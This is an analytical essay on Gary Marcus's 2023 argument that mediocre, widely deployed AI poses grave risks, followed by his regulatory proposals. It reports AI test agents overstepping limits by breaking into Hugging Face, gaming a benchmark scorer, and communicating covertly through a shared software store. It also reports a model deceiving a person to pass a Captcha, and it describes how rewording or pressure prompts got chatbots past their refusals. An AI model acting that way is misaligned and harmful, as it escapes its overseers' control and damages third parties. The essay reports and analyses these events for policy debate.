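# Gary Marcus's "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" argument for regulating current AI

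## What does Marcus mean by "AI risk ≠ AGI risk"?

In a blog post of 28 March 2023, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Gary Marcus argued that artificial intelligence can do serious harm long before it matches human intelligence, because people already depend on faulty systems and criminals can already use them. This argument later became the basis of his case for regulating the AI now on sale. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind ChatGPT. His 2019 book with Ernest Davis, *Rebooting AI*, argued that the field's methods were not producing machines people could trust.

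Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, though writers define it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and propose to measure AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it more loosely as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not all that general either. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The vagueness of these terms troubles Marcus less than most writers on the subject, because he wants his argument to hold however AGI is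 defined.

The systems he had in mind were large language models (LLMs), the core of ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers train these models to predict text, so a model answers a question with words that its training makes likely. This does not guarantee that the answer is true. A plausible but false answer is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests reward right answers and penalise admissions of doubt, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. They wrote that the problem persisted even in the best systems of the day. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

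### The week of the post

On 25 March 2023, CBS published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then still working with Google. Hinton said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. When asked about the odds of AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable" (CBS News, 2023, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In*). Marcus shared the remark on Twitter with a thought experiment of his own, and hundreds of people joined in, including Elon Musk.

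The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which was circulating the same week, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Marcus, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed it. Signatories did not have to agree on which danger was the worst, because the letter covers floods of propaganda and the loss of jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. A few weeks later, in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus explained that he had doubts about the details but had endorsed the letter as a call to slow down and work on making AI trustworthy.

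Some people complained that Marcus was focusing too much on the short term, others that he was focusing too much on the long term. One colleague worried that the letter would stir up unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Others were so surprised to see him side with Hinton that they asked whether he had changed his mind about LLMs. He had not changed his mind. He still called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not see rapidly self-improving machines as an immediate possibility. His post explains how someone can hold these views and still be alarmed.

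Marcus may have overstated his difference from Hinton. He took Hinton's worry to be about losing control of self-improving machines. But in the transcript in *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hinton moves straight from "not inconceivable" to the political system, which "needs everybody to be sensible". Moments earlier, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them. This worry about people misusing AI is close to Marcus's own.

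### The argument in steps

Marcus did not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. The damage an actor can do depends on its power as well as its intelligence, and power often comes down to access, meaning what the actor can reach and operate.
2. LLMs are unreliable.
3. Very many people use LLMs, and companies are connecting them to other software and, through it, to the world.
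4. Criminals and terrorists know about LLMs and can use them.
5. So AI can cause grave harm without AGI.
6. So people should act on these risks now, whether or not AGI is near.

The claims about power, reliability, use and criminals are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. If they are true, grave harm is possible. The call to action is a value judgement, because facts about LLMs don't determine how much effort a society should devote to a danger whose probability nobody knows. A reader could accept everything up to that point and still think it is too early to act.

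Marcus uses "MAI risk" to mean the risk from "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed. He judges how widely AI is deployed by both how many people use it and how much access it has to the world. His example of access was Adept.AI, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. He contrasts MAI risk with "AGI risk", which he defines as the risk of superintelligent machines beyond our control. This definition treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, as many people did at the time.

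Marcus means only that AGI risk is one part of AI risk. The ≠ sign in the title is a little stronger than the post, since a reader might take it to mean that AGI risk is imaginary or somebody else's subject. He writes that the choice between present and future dangers is "not an either/or situation", and he treats current models as a dress rehearsal for later, less controllable ones.

Mediocrity matters more once a system is popular, because wider use can produce more failures even as the system improves. To illustrate with invented numbers (not Marcus's), suppose a system fails in 1% of uses and people use it 1 million times. That makes 10,000 failures. If its developers then cut the failure rate to 0.1% but use grows to 100 million, there are 100,000 failures. The total rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In this example, the company can truthfully advertise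 that each use is ten times safer, while a regulator worries that society has ten times as many failures to deal with.

This calculation leaves out how bad each failure is. A false answer in a chat window may waste a few minutes of someone's time, if they notice it. The same error does much more harm in a system that can move money or delete files, which is why Marcus cares about what systems can access as well as how much they are used. The calculation also leaves out benefits, and a hundred times as many uses presumably did much more good. Use also doesn't always grow fast enough to offset a falling failure rate. If use stays at 100 million and the failure rate drops to 0.001%, only 1,000 failures remain. Scale is a reason to look at totals as well as rates, but the totals can rise or fall.

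### Access and intelligence

Marcus's argument depends mostly on his claim about power. He observes that people of no particular genius have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that the critical factor was often what they had access to. His example is a fool with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world with modest intelligence and "a surplus of ill-deserved access".

The fool with the launch codes is a good counterexample to the claim that only a superior intelligence could cause a catastrophe. But the catastrophe also requires that somebody built the weapons, that somebody let the fool have the codes, and that the fool launches the weapons, deliberately or by mistake. The chatbots of March 2023 had nothing like those codes. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how much access companies and their customers give AI systems, which can't be learned by testing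 a model in isolation.

Intelligence and access are also harder to separate than the example of the fool suggests. Marcus cites an OpenAI finding that an LLM could trick a human into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out. The model got past a barrier by deceiving someone, which takes some ability. People who fear superintelligence can similarly argue that a capable enough system could get the codes without being given them. Marcus can accept this, because he needs only the claim that access makes a dim system dangerous, and that holds even if intelligence is a way of getting access.

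Marcus has since applied the claim to AI agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he compares them to cars with defective brakes, which are harmless until someone drives them.

### From phishing to war

For evidence about criminals, Marcus turned to *ChatGPT* (2023), a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol had brought together its specialists in organised crime, cybercrime and counterterrorism to explore how criminals might use the chatbot. They found that it could write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, without the spelling mistakes that used to give such emails away. It could also imitate a particular person's style, fake social media enthusiasm for a fraudulent investment, produce propaganda quickly, and write simple malicious code for people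 who could not program. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse obviously harmful requests, but users could get round many of the refusals by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. When the specialists checked GPT-4, which OpenAI had meant to be safer, all the criminal uses still worked, and some of the harmful responses were more advanced.

Europol's experts tested ChatGPT, though, and did not count crimes committed with it. They acknowledged that everything it told them was already freely available on the internet, but ChatGPT made the information quicker to find and easier to follow. The case is strongest for fraud, because much of what a fraudster needs is convincing text in bulk. It is weak for terrorism, where the examples are propaganda and looking up subjects such as terrorism financing and anonymous file sharing.

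Fraud also complicates Marcus's emphasis on "mediocre" AI, because unreliability hinders criminals too. Somebody who sends out a million phishing emails can tolerate a few thousand duds, but somebody trying to make a pathogen can't tolerate a faulty recipe. Marcus therefore has two arguments, one about accidents, where the danger comes from the system's flaws, and one about misuse, where it comes from what the system does well. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) summed up his position almost entirely as misuse, and the post's darkest passages do emphasize it. Both arguments concern control, which Marcus calls "the real issue". Developers who cannot get a model to tell the truth reliably may not be able to get it to refuse reliably either, and Europol's experience with the refusals fits that. However, a more dependable model would cause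 fewer accidents but might be more useful to criminals.

Marcus goes much further than the police did. He writes that LLM-assisted terrorism, perhaps together with mass propaganda, might set off a nuclear war, or that somebody might purposely release a disease worse than covid-19. Very many people could die and civilisation could break down, even if some of humanity survived.

Marcus does not spell out the steps in between. For a war, presumably, terrorists would have to carry out an attack they could not have managed without the model. A government would have to blame a nuclear-armed rival, perhaps because of forged evidence, and then leaders on both sides would have to escalate. Each step is imaginable, but the chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If three steps each had a one-in-ten chance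 (made-up figures again), the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Some of that risk would exist without LLMs, so only the added risk should be attributed to AI. "Grave harm" in Marcus's argument thus covers both fraud, which Europol's experts had good reason to expect, and a nuclear war for which he offers a possible beginning and an ending.

Marcus does not estimate how likely these scenarios are. "We have no earthly idea," he writes, and the 1% in his tweet was "just a thought experiment". He insists only that the probability is not zero. That is candid, but the same is true of remote risks such as an asteroid strike. He also applies Hinton's "not inconceivable" both to his own scenarios and to some of those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If being "not inconceivable" is enough to make a scenario worth attention,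 both sets qualify. Marcus's reason for starting with the near-term dangers must therefore be timing, since LLMs were already in people's hands and he did not expect self-improving machines soon. He was never very concerned about extinction itself. He did not sign that spring's public statement on it, and in an interview that the Taipei Times (2023) ran in June he said that the scenarios were "not that concrete".

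### Brickley's objection

Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, pushed back, saying he wanted AI ranked against the other dangers the world faces. The concern is reasonable because people have only so much money, worry and legislative time, and an alarming story about AI is a poor reason to divert any of it from something worse.

Marcus agreed with Brickley that there was a lot to worry about but called the ranking "a bit of a red-herring", because AI needed serious attention now whether it ranked first or tenth. He argued that doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. Car accidents kill fewer than either, yet nobody concludes that we should scrap seat-belt laws, and the existence of guns is no reason to stop caring about lead paint. He added that AI may make several of the other dangers worse, including pandemics, rogue nuclear launches and the misuse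 of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

The medical examples establish that a danger need not be the biggest one to deserve action, but they are rather favourable to Marcus's argument. A seat belt costs little, and a seat-belt law takes nothing away from cancer research. Governments also know roughly how many people die on the roads and how many of them a belt would have saved. Nobody needs to rank dangers before adopting a remedy that cheap and well understood. The six-month pause that Marcus had just endorsed would have cost more, and its effects were less well understood.

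The seat belt example doesn't help when two causes compete for the same researcher or committee hearing, because then they have to be compared. The comparison need not be the one Brickley asked for. The size of a danger is a poor guide by itself, because what matters is how much harm the next hour or the next million dollars would prevent. Spending on sepsis could be better than spending on cancer if a small amount would prevent a lot of harm, and even the tenth-largest danger on a list could be the best use of the next dollar. But making this case for AI requires an estimate of what a particular measure would achieve, and someone who has no earthly idea of the probabilities can't give one. Marcus's answer to the people who accused him of choosing the wrong risks, that there is "enough risk to go around", has the same gap. It is quite possibly true, but it doesn't help a researcher decide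 what to work on this year.

His remark that AI could worsen the other dangers is the better reply. If AI makes a pandemic more likely, it is a mistake to list AI and pandemics as separate dangers, and someone who fears pandemics most has a reason to care about AI. The strength of that reason depends on how much AI adds to a danger that would exist without it. Europol acknowledged that the criminal know-how ChatGPT provided was already online, which is some reason to think that ChatGPT did not yet add very much in March 2023.

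## Have present AI systems proved as dangerous as he said?

The systems that worried Marcus in March 2023 are long out of date, and companies have given their successors access to far more of the world. If he was right, these newer models should still fail unpredictably, their wider access should be turning those failures into damage, and criminals and propagandists should be getting real use out of them.

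### Are they still unreliable?

An agent that fails 10% of the time is much less of a problem if its owner knows which tasks it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of predictability, using ideas from aviation and nuclear safety. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time. Their twelve measures fall into four groups.

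| Dimension | What it asks | Results in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope when a tool fails or someone rewords the request? | Good with faulty tools; modest gains with rewording |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Confidence fits the average success rate better, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
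| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Markedly fewer violations; severe ones are rare |

The main consistency measure shows why a success rate is not enough. An agent that succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance at every task scores 0.04, though both succeed in 60% of attempts. A manager could safely give the first agent its 60 tasks and leave the rest to people, but there is no safe way to divide the work with the second.

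Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is good evidence for Marcus's claim that making models more capable does not make them more reliable.

The measures deliberately exclude the success rate, so new models may fail less often than old ones even if they are no more consistent. The overall score, which stayed flat, also excludes safety, because Rabanser and colleagues feared that an average would hide rare disasters. That reason is sensible, but safety is the dimension closest to Marcus's worry, and it improved, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

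In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus gives another reason to distrust agents, which is that tasks with many steps offer many chances for error. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. But at 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of such tasks, so a small improvement in each step can make a long task practical. Agents can also often catch their own errors.

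Chatbots still get simple facts wrong. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

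Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The gap between the chatbots is awkward for Marcus as well as Anthropic, because he blames the underlying technology. If one LLM product makes a third as many errors as another, much of the problem lies in how companies build and test them.

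A separate test had worse results overall. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead a voter. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

These tests counted bad answers, and nobody knows how many people missed a vote because of those answers. Voters also get things wrong without chatbots. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues became better informed, about as much as people who used search engines. So chatbots are still faulty and widely used, as Marcus said, but there is little evidence that their ordinary mistakes cause grave harm.

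### Did disinformation win elections?

In June 2023 Marcus made a much bolder prediction about misuse. *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) quotes him as saying that elections would go to people "better at spreading disinformation", who might then change the rules and make democracy very difficult. He gave no date or country. People who spread disinformation also won elections before ChatGPT, so testing his prediction fairly means checking whether AI-made falsehoods changed a result.

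The 2024 elections were the first major test of the forecast. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both also worked on the reliability study, examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. They found that half were not deceptive and that the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI.

More recent campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations (The Record, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, but their AI-written social media comments appeared to attract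 little attention. OpenAI can only describe the operations it caught, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

Marcus was right that propagandists would use the tools, but his forecast about who would win has not come true. He seems to have overestimated how much the supply of text matters. LLMs make text almost free, but a propagandist also needs people to read it, believe it and vote differently.

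Chatbots may even help against some propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots did better than search engines, although the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

A newer form of manipulation combines misuse with unreliability. Campaigns and influence operations now write material hoping chatbots will repeat it, according to the NPR report that Bot Mutiny summarizes. When the Dewey Square researchers asked about opponents' criticisms of candidates, the chatbots tended to draw on less trustworthy sites. People who plant falsehoods this way can reach the chatbot's users without having to find their own audience.

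NPR also tested whether the companies could stop their chatbots from recommending candidates. All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini offered lists of candidates to two fictional voters, one liberal and one conservative. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit such answers and did not reflect normal use. That is a fair objection about how often this happens, but people who misuse chatbots also try to elicit answers. ChatGPT's refusals still have the weakness that Europol found in 2023.

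### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents did.

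OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began using it to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

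Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to get the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

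OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside investigation also had serious limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their remit did not include assessing the extent of the damage.

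The incident supports Marcus's claim that access matters. Hundreds of clever agents could have done nothing to Hugging Face without the shared store, the login details that one agent found, and a way onto the internet. But somebody gave the nuclear codes to the fool in Marcus's example, whereas OpenAI's agents obtained a message board and a route to another company's servers by exploiting what they already had. OpenAI had not meant to give them either.

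The incident also fits poorly with his idea of MAI risk, the danger from mediocre AI in wide use. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

### Too unreliable or too capable?

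In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) still argues that the problem with machines is that they are "too unreliable" to deserve trust, rather than "too smart", and that people are giving them too much power. He would prefer deterministic software, which does the same thing every time, and observes that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own.

The comparison with search engines is weaker than it looks. An ordinary search engine cannot hack a website, so its safety may have nothing to do with determinism. A deterministic agent that broke out of its test environment every time would be consistent but no safer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not want.

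Still, Marcus's reading explains a good deal about July. The agents misjudged the scorer, went far outside their assignment and launched an elaborate, unnecessary attack. OpenAI's barriers were also poor. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks with the right tools. He thinks the event surprises only people who assume that OpenAI's test environments are better sealed. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) mocks the agents for being "loud", since Hugging Face noticed more than 17,000 of their actions and queries.

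A rival reading is that the agents were dangerous because they were good at what they did. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called them "agents of incredible intelligence" in pursuit of a dull goal. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A chatbot from March 2023, given an impossible task, would most likely have made something up and stopped. The agents of 2026 found one another, divided up the work and kept at it for days. Some deliberately risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

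Ptacek's remark does little to weaken this reading. Even if he is right that a 2025 model with special tools had enough skill, and a 2026 model wasn't needed, both are far more capable than the chatbots Marcus was writing about in 2023. The noise is not good evidence of incompetence either, because Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that their attempts at concealment were mostly aimed at the scorer.

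However, capability alone doesn't explain why the agents ignored the limits of their task. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. In the airline tests, each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules, the opposite of what we would expect if danger simply rose with ability.

The two readings may fit together better under the safety measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, which multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation. Marcus concentrates on the chance, but ability and access mostly affect the severity, because a system that can do more can also do more damage. In a hypothetical case where violations fell from 4% of tasks to 1% while the average damage rose tenfold, the expected harm would be two and a half times as high, even though the agent broke rules less often. On this view, Marcus is right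 that people shouldn't trust these systems but wrong to treat their growing ability as irrelevant.

He could reply that by "unreliable" he means more than erratic. In the same post he calls for a pause on "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. The July agents fit that description. But this broader meaning of "unreliable" also covers a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, which is what people who fear superintelligence worry about, so he can't use the word to show that skill is not part of the problem.

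In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists harms including fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the use of artists' and writers' work without permission, and "cognitive surrender". He adds a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October", but concedes that the effects on jobs have been more modest than some people expected. Nearly everything on the list is something people do with AI that works well enough for their purposes. A more reliable image generator, for example, would make better fake pornography. Cognitive surrender is the clearest exception, since relying on a chatbot's judgement is worse when the chatbot is often wrong.

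The list is also a poor basis for his suggestion that generative AI may have been "a net detriment to society". He doesn't estimate the size of any harm or how much of it would have happened anyway. He bases his account of the benefits largely on an economist's argument that many expected gains have not appeared, though he mentions friends who have got a lot out of AI, mainly for coding.

### The "off-ramp" three years on

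Marcus's claim that LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI has held up poorly. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

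Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, has been just as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap of about 30 points gives Marcus some support, since it shows how much a model's performance can still depend on the set-up. But a technology that leads away from general intelligence should not have improved this much on a test built to measure it.

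A narrower version of the claim may still be true. Today's systems add a great deal to text prediction, including training by trial and error and the use of outside tools, so plain LLMs may not have been enough. But these systems still have LLMs at their core, as Marcus himself says. A proof and a benchmark also don't establish that AI matches people across most kinds of thinking. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus maintains that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually".

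If Marcus was wrong about the off-ramp, that does not weaken his case for acting now, because none of its premises depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is closer than he thought, there is more reason to hurry.

His account of where the danger lies is harder to defend. He prioritized the risks of mediocre, widely deployed AI partly because he did not expect self-improving machines soon. If LLM-based systems keep improving this quickly, some of the worst risks may come from highly capable models that hardly anyone uses. The model behind most of the July attack, for example, had no customers.

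## What regulation does he argue for, and does it follow?

Marcus's first remedy was a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI, which he called for in his TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), a few weeks after the post. He and the AI researcher Anka Reuel made the same case in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist. As Marcus summarised the plan on his blog, the agency would be neutral and would have "buy-in" from governments, large technology companies, universities and non-profits. It would therefore depend on goodwill, and a company could ignore findings it disliked. In slides for a later presentation, Marcus noted that a voluntary agency was a good start but might not be enough in the long run.

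On 16 May 2023 Marcus made a stronger proposal to a US Senate subcommittee, testifying beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He asked for a Cabinet-level organisation devoted to AI, arguing that the risks were numerous, the technology moved fast and somebody needed to follow it full time. He wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. He also called for eventually creating a global institution for AI safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international body could get authority over developers everywhere, Marcus said the question was "probably over my pay grade".

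All three witnesses accepted some regulation but disagreed about when it should apply. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses, with the strictest rules where the stakes were highest, and saw no need for a new agency. Marcus proposes in his slides that a regulator approve AI systems before "widespread deployment", as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and that auditors check them afterwards.

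Marcus's own argument partly supports Montgomery. If the danger depends on what a system can access, a model that suggests recipes needs different rules from the same model controlling a bank's payments, and banks already have regulators. Regulating each use this way works for accidents, because some company chose to connect the model to the payments, but it works less well for misuse. Fraudsters won't seek a regulator's approval before using a chatbot, so a rule meant to hinder them has to bind the developer.

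Requiring a licence only for wide deployment makes sense for someone worried about mediocre AI, and it lets small companies experiment without one. But it doesn't cover dangerous systems that are still in the lab, such as the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A capability threshold like Altman's might have covered that model.

### Hawley's alternative

Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. He suggested that Congress instead create a federal right of action, so that anyone harmed by AI, for instance by false medical or election information, could sue the developer, alone or in a class action. Marcus quotes the exchange at length in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026).

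Marcus replied that lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers rich but would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. He also thought it was unclear how copyright applied to AI, or whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, protected AI companies too. He thought the law had no good way to deal with "wholesale misinformation", where somebody produces billions of falsehoods. Hawley asked whether the courts would really be slower than Congress. He said the threat of a suit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face one for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus said he did not want to rule litigation out.

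Hawley was right that a company may change its behaviour long before any verdict. But lawsuits work much better for some harms than for others. At the hearing, Marcus gave the example of a law professor whom a chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The professor knows what happened and whose product did it. A case might still fail, because defamation usually depends on intent and a machine has none, as Marcus pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. A million voters who each saw a little more propaganda would find it harder to sue, since none of them can show how it harmed them. And after a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so liability gives it no further reason to be careful.

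Marcus took regulatory capture seriously, calling it a "nightmare" on one of his slides, but his answer to Hawley did not address it. His main safeguard was the independent scientists, who could examine the systems without having a stake in selling them. They could find problems, but someone in government would still have to act on their findings.

In September 2026, Marcus returned to the subject because some investors, including Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, were presenting liability as a reason not to regulate. He answered that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who said governments already require standards, compliance checks, incident investigations and liability for cars, planes, drugs and finance.

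These measures also strengthen one another, because plaintiffs can use incident reports as evidence and courts can judge carelessness against published standards. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both regulation and liability. The comparison with aviation is weakest on testing, because aviation engineers have well-established tests, such as loading a wing until it breaks, but there is no agreed test for whether a general-purpose AI system is safe.

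### The programme of *Taming Silicon Valley*

Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) added much more. The publicity on Leigh Bureau's *Taming Silicon Valley* page promises eight suggestions, while Marcus told Hendrix that he had ended up with "11 or something like that". The main proposals are these:

| Proposal | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Developers use people's work without paying | Developers list their training data and license what they use |
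| Transparency | Outsiders cannot check for bias or known dangers | Developers disclose risks, label AI-made content and report incidents to a public database |
| Liability | Society pays for the harm that AI products do | Courts make the companies pay |
| Layered oversight | Companies have reasons to overlook their own faults | Several independent checks, before and after release |
| A national agency | Congress is slow, and existing agencies leave gaps | Specialists write rules and keep them up to date |
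| Tax reform | Harmful products can be as profitable as useful ones | Tax incentives favour "pro-social" AI |
| Public research | Industry bets on one kind of AI | Government funds kinds that may be easier to control |
| International governance | National rules stop at the border | A global agency coordinates them |

Marcus said creating the agency was the best single thing Congress could do, though he told Hendrix he did not expect it soon. His model was again the FDA. He said that nobody wants senators poring over the trial data for the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and that they are no better placed to judge each new version of GPT. However, the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so it knows what to test. A chatbot has no such list, so an AI agency would have to choose which of its thousands of uses to examine.

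The case for liability rests on externalities, the costs that a business imposes on other people. In the excerpt *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), Marcus complains that AI companies expect the public to bear the cost of disinformation and voice-clone fraud "without them paying a nickel". Liability would make companies pay after the damage, while taxes could change what they build. But a tax break for good AI requires officials to decide which AI is good, and people may use the same model to tutor a child and to write phishing emails.

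Marcus supports his case for transparency with an index by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who rated ten companies on 100 factors. All ten failed, and the highest score was Meta's 54%. He also wants companies to disclose the dangers they know about, and gives the example of Ford, which knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode and kept quiet.

Testing, audits and incident reports follow fairly directly from Marcus's 2023 argument, since they could reveal failures before too many people depend on a system. Liability gives developers a reason to fix those failures. Data rights need a separate argument about fairness, because a chatbot whose developer had paid for every book in its training data could still invent facts and help fraudsters. The case for public research rests partly on Marcus's belief that LLMs are the wrong technology, which has become harder to defend. But governments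 still have enough reason to fund research on how to control AI, since companies may neglect it when it doesn't make their products more profitable.

### Two reviewers' objections

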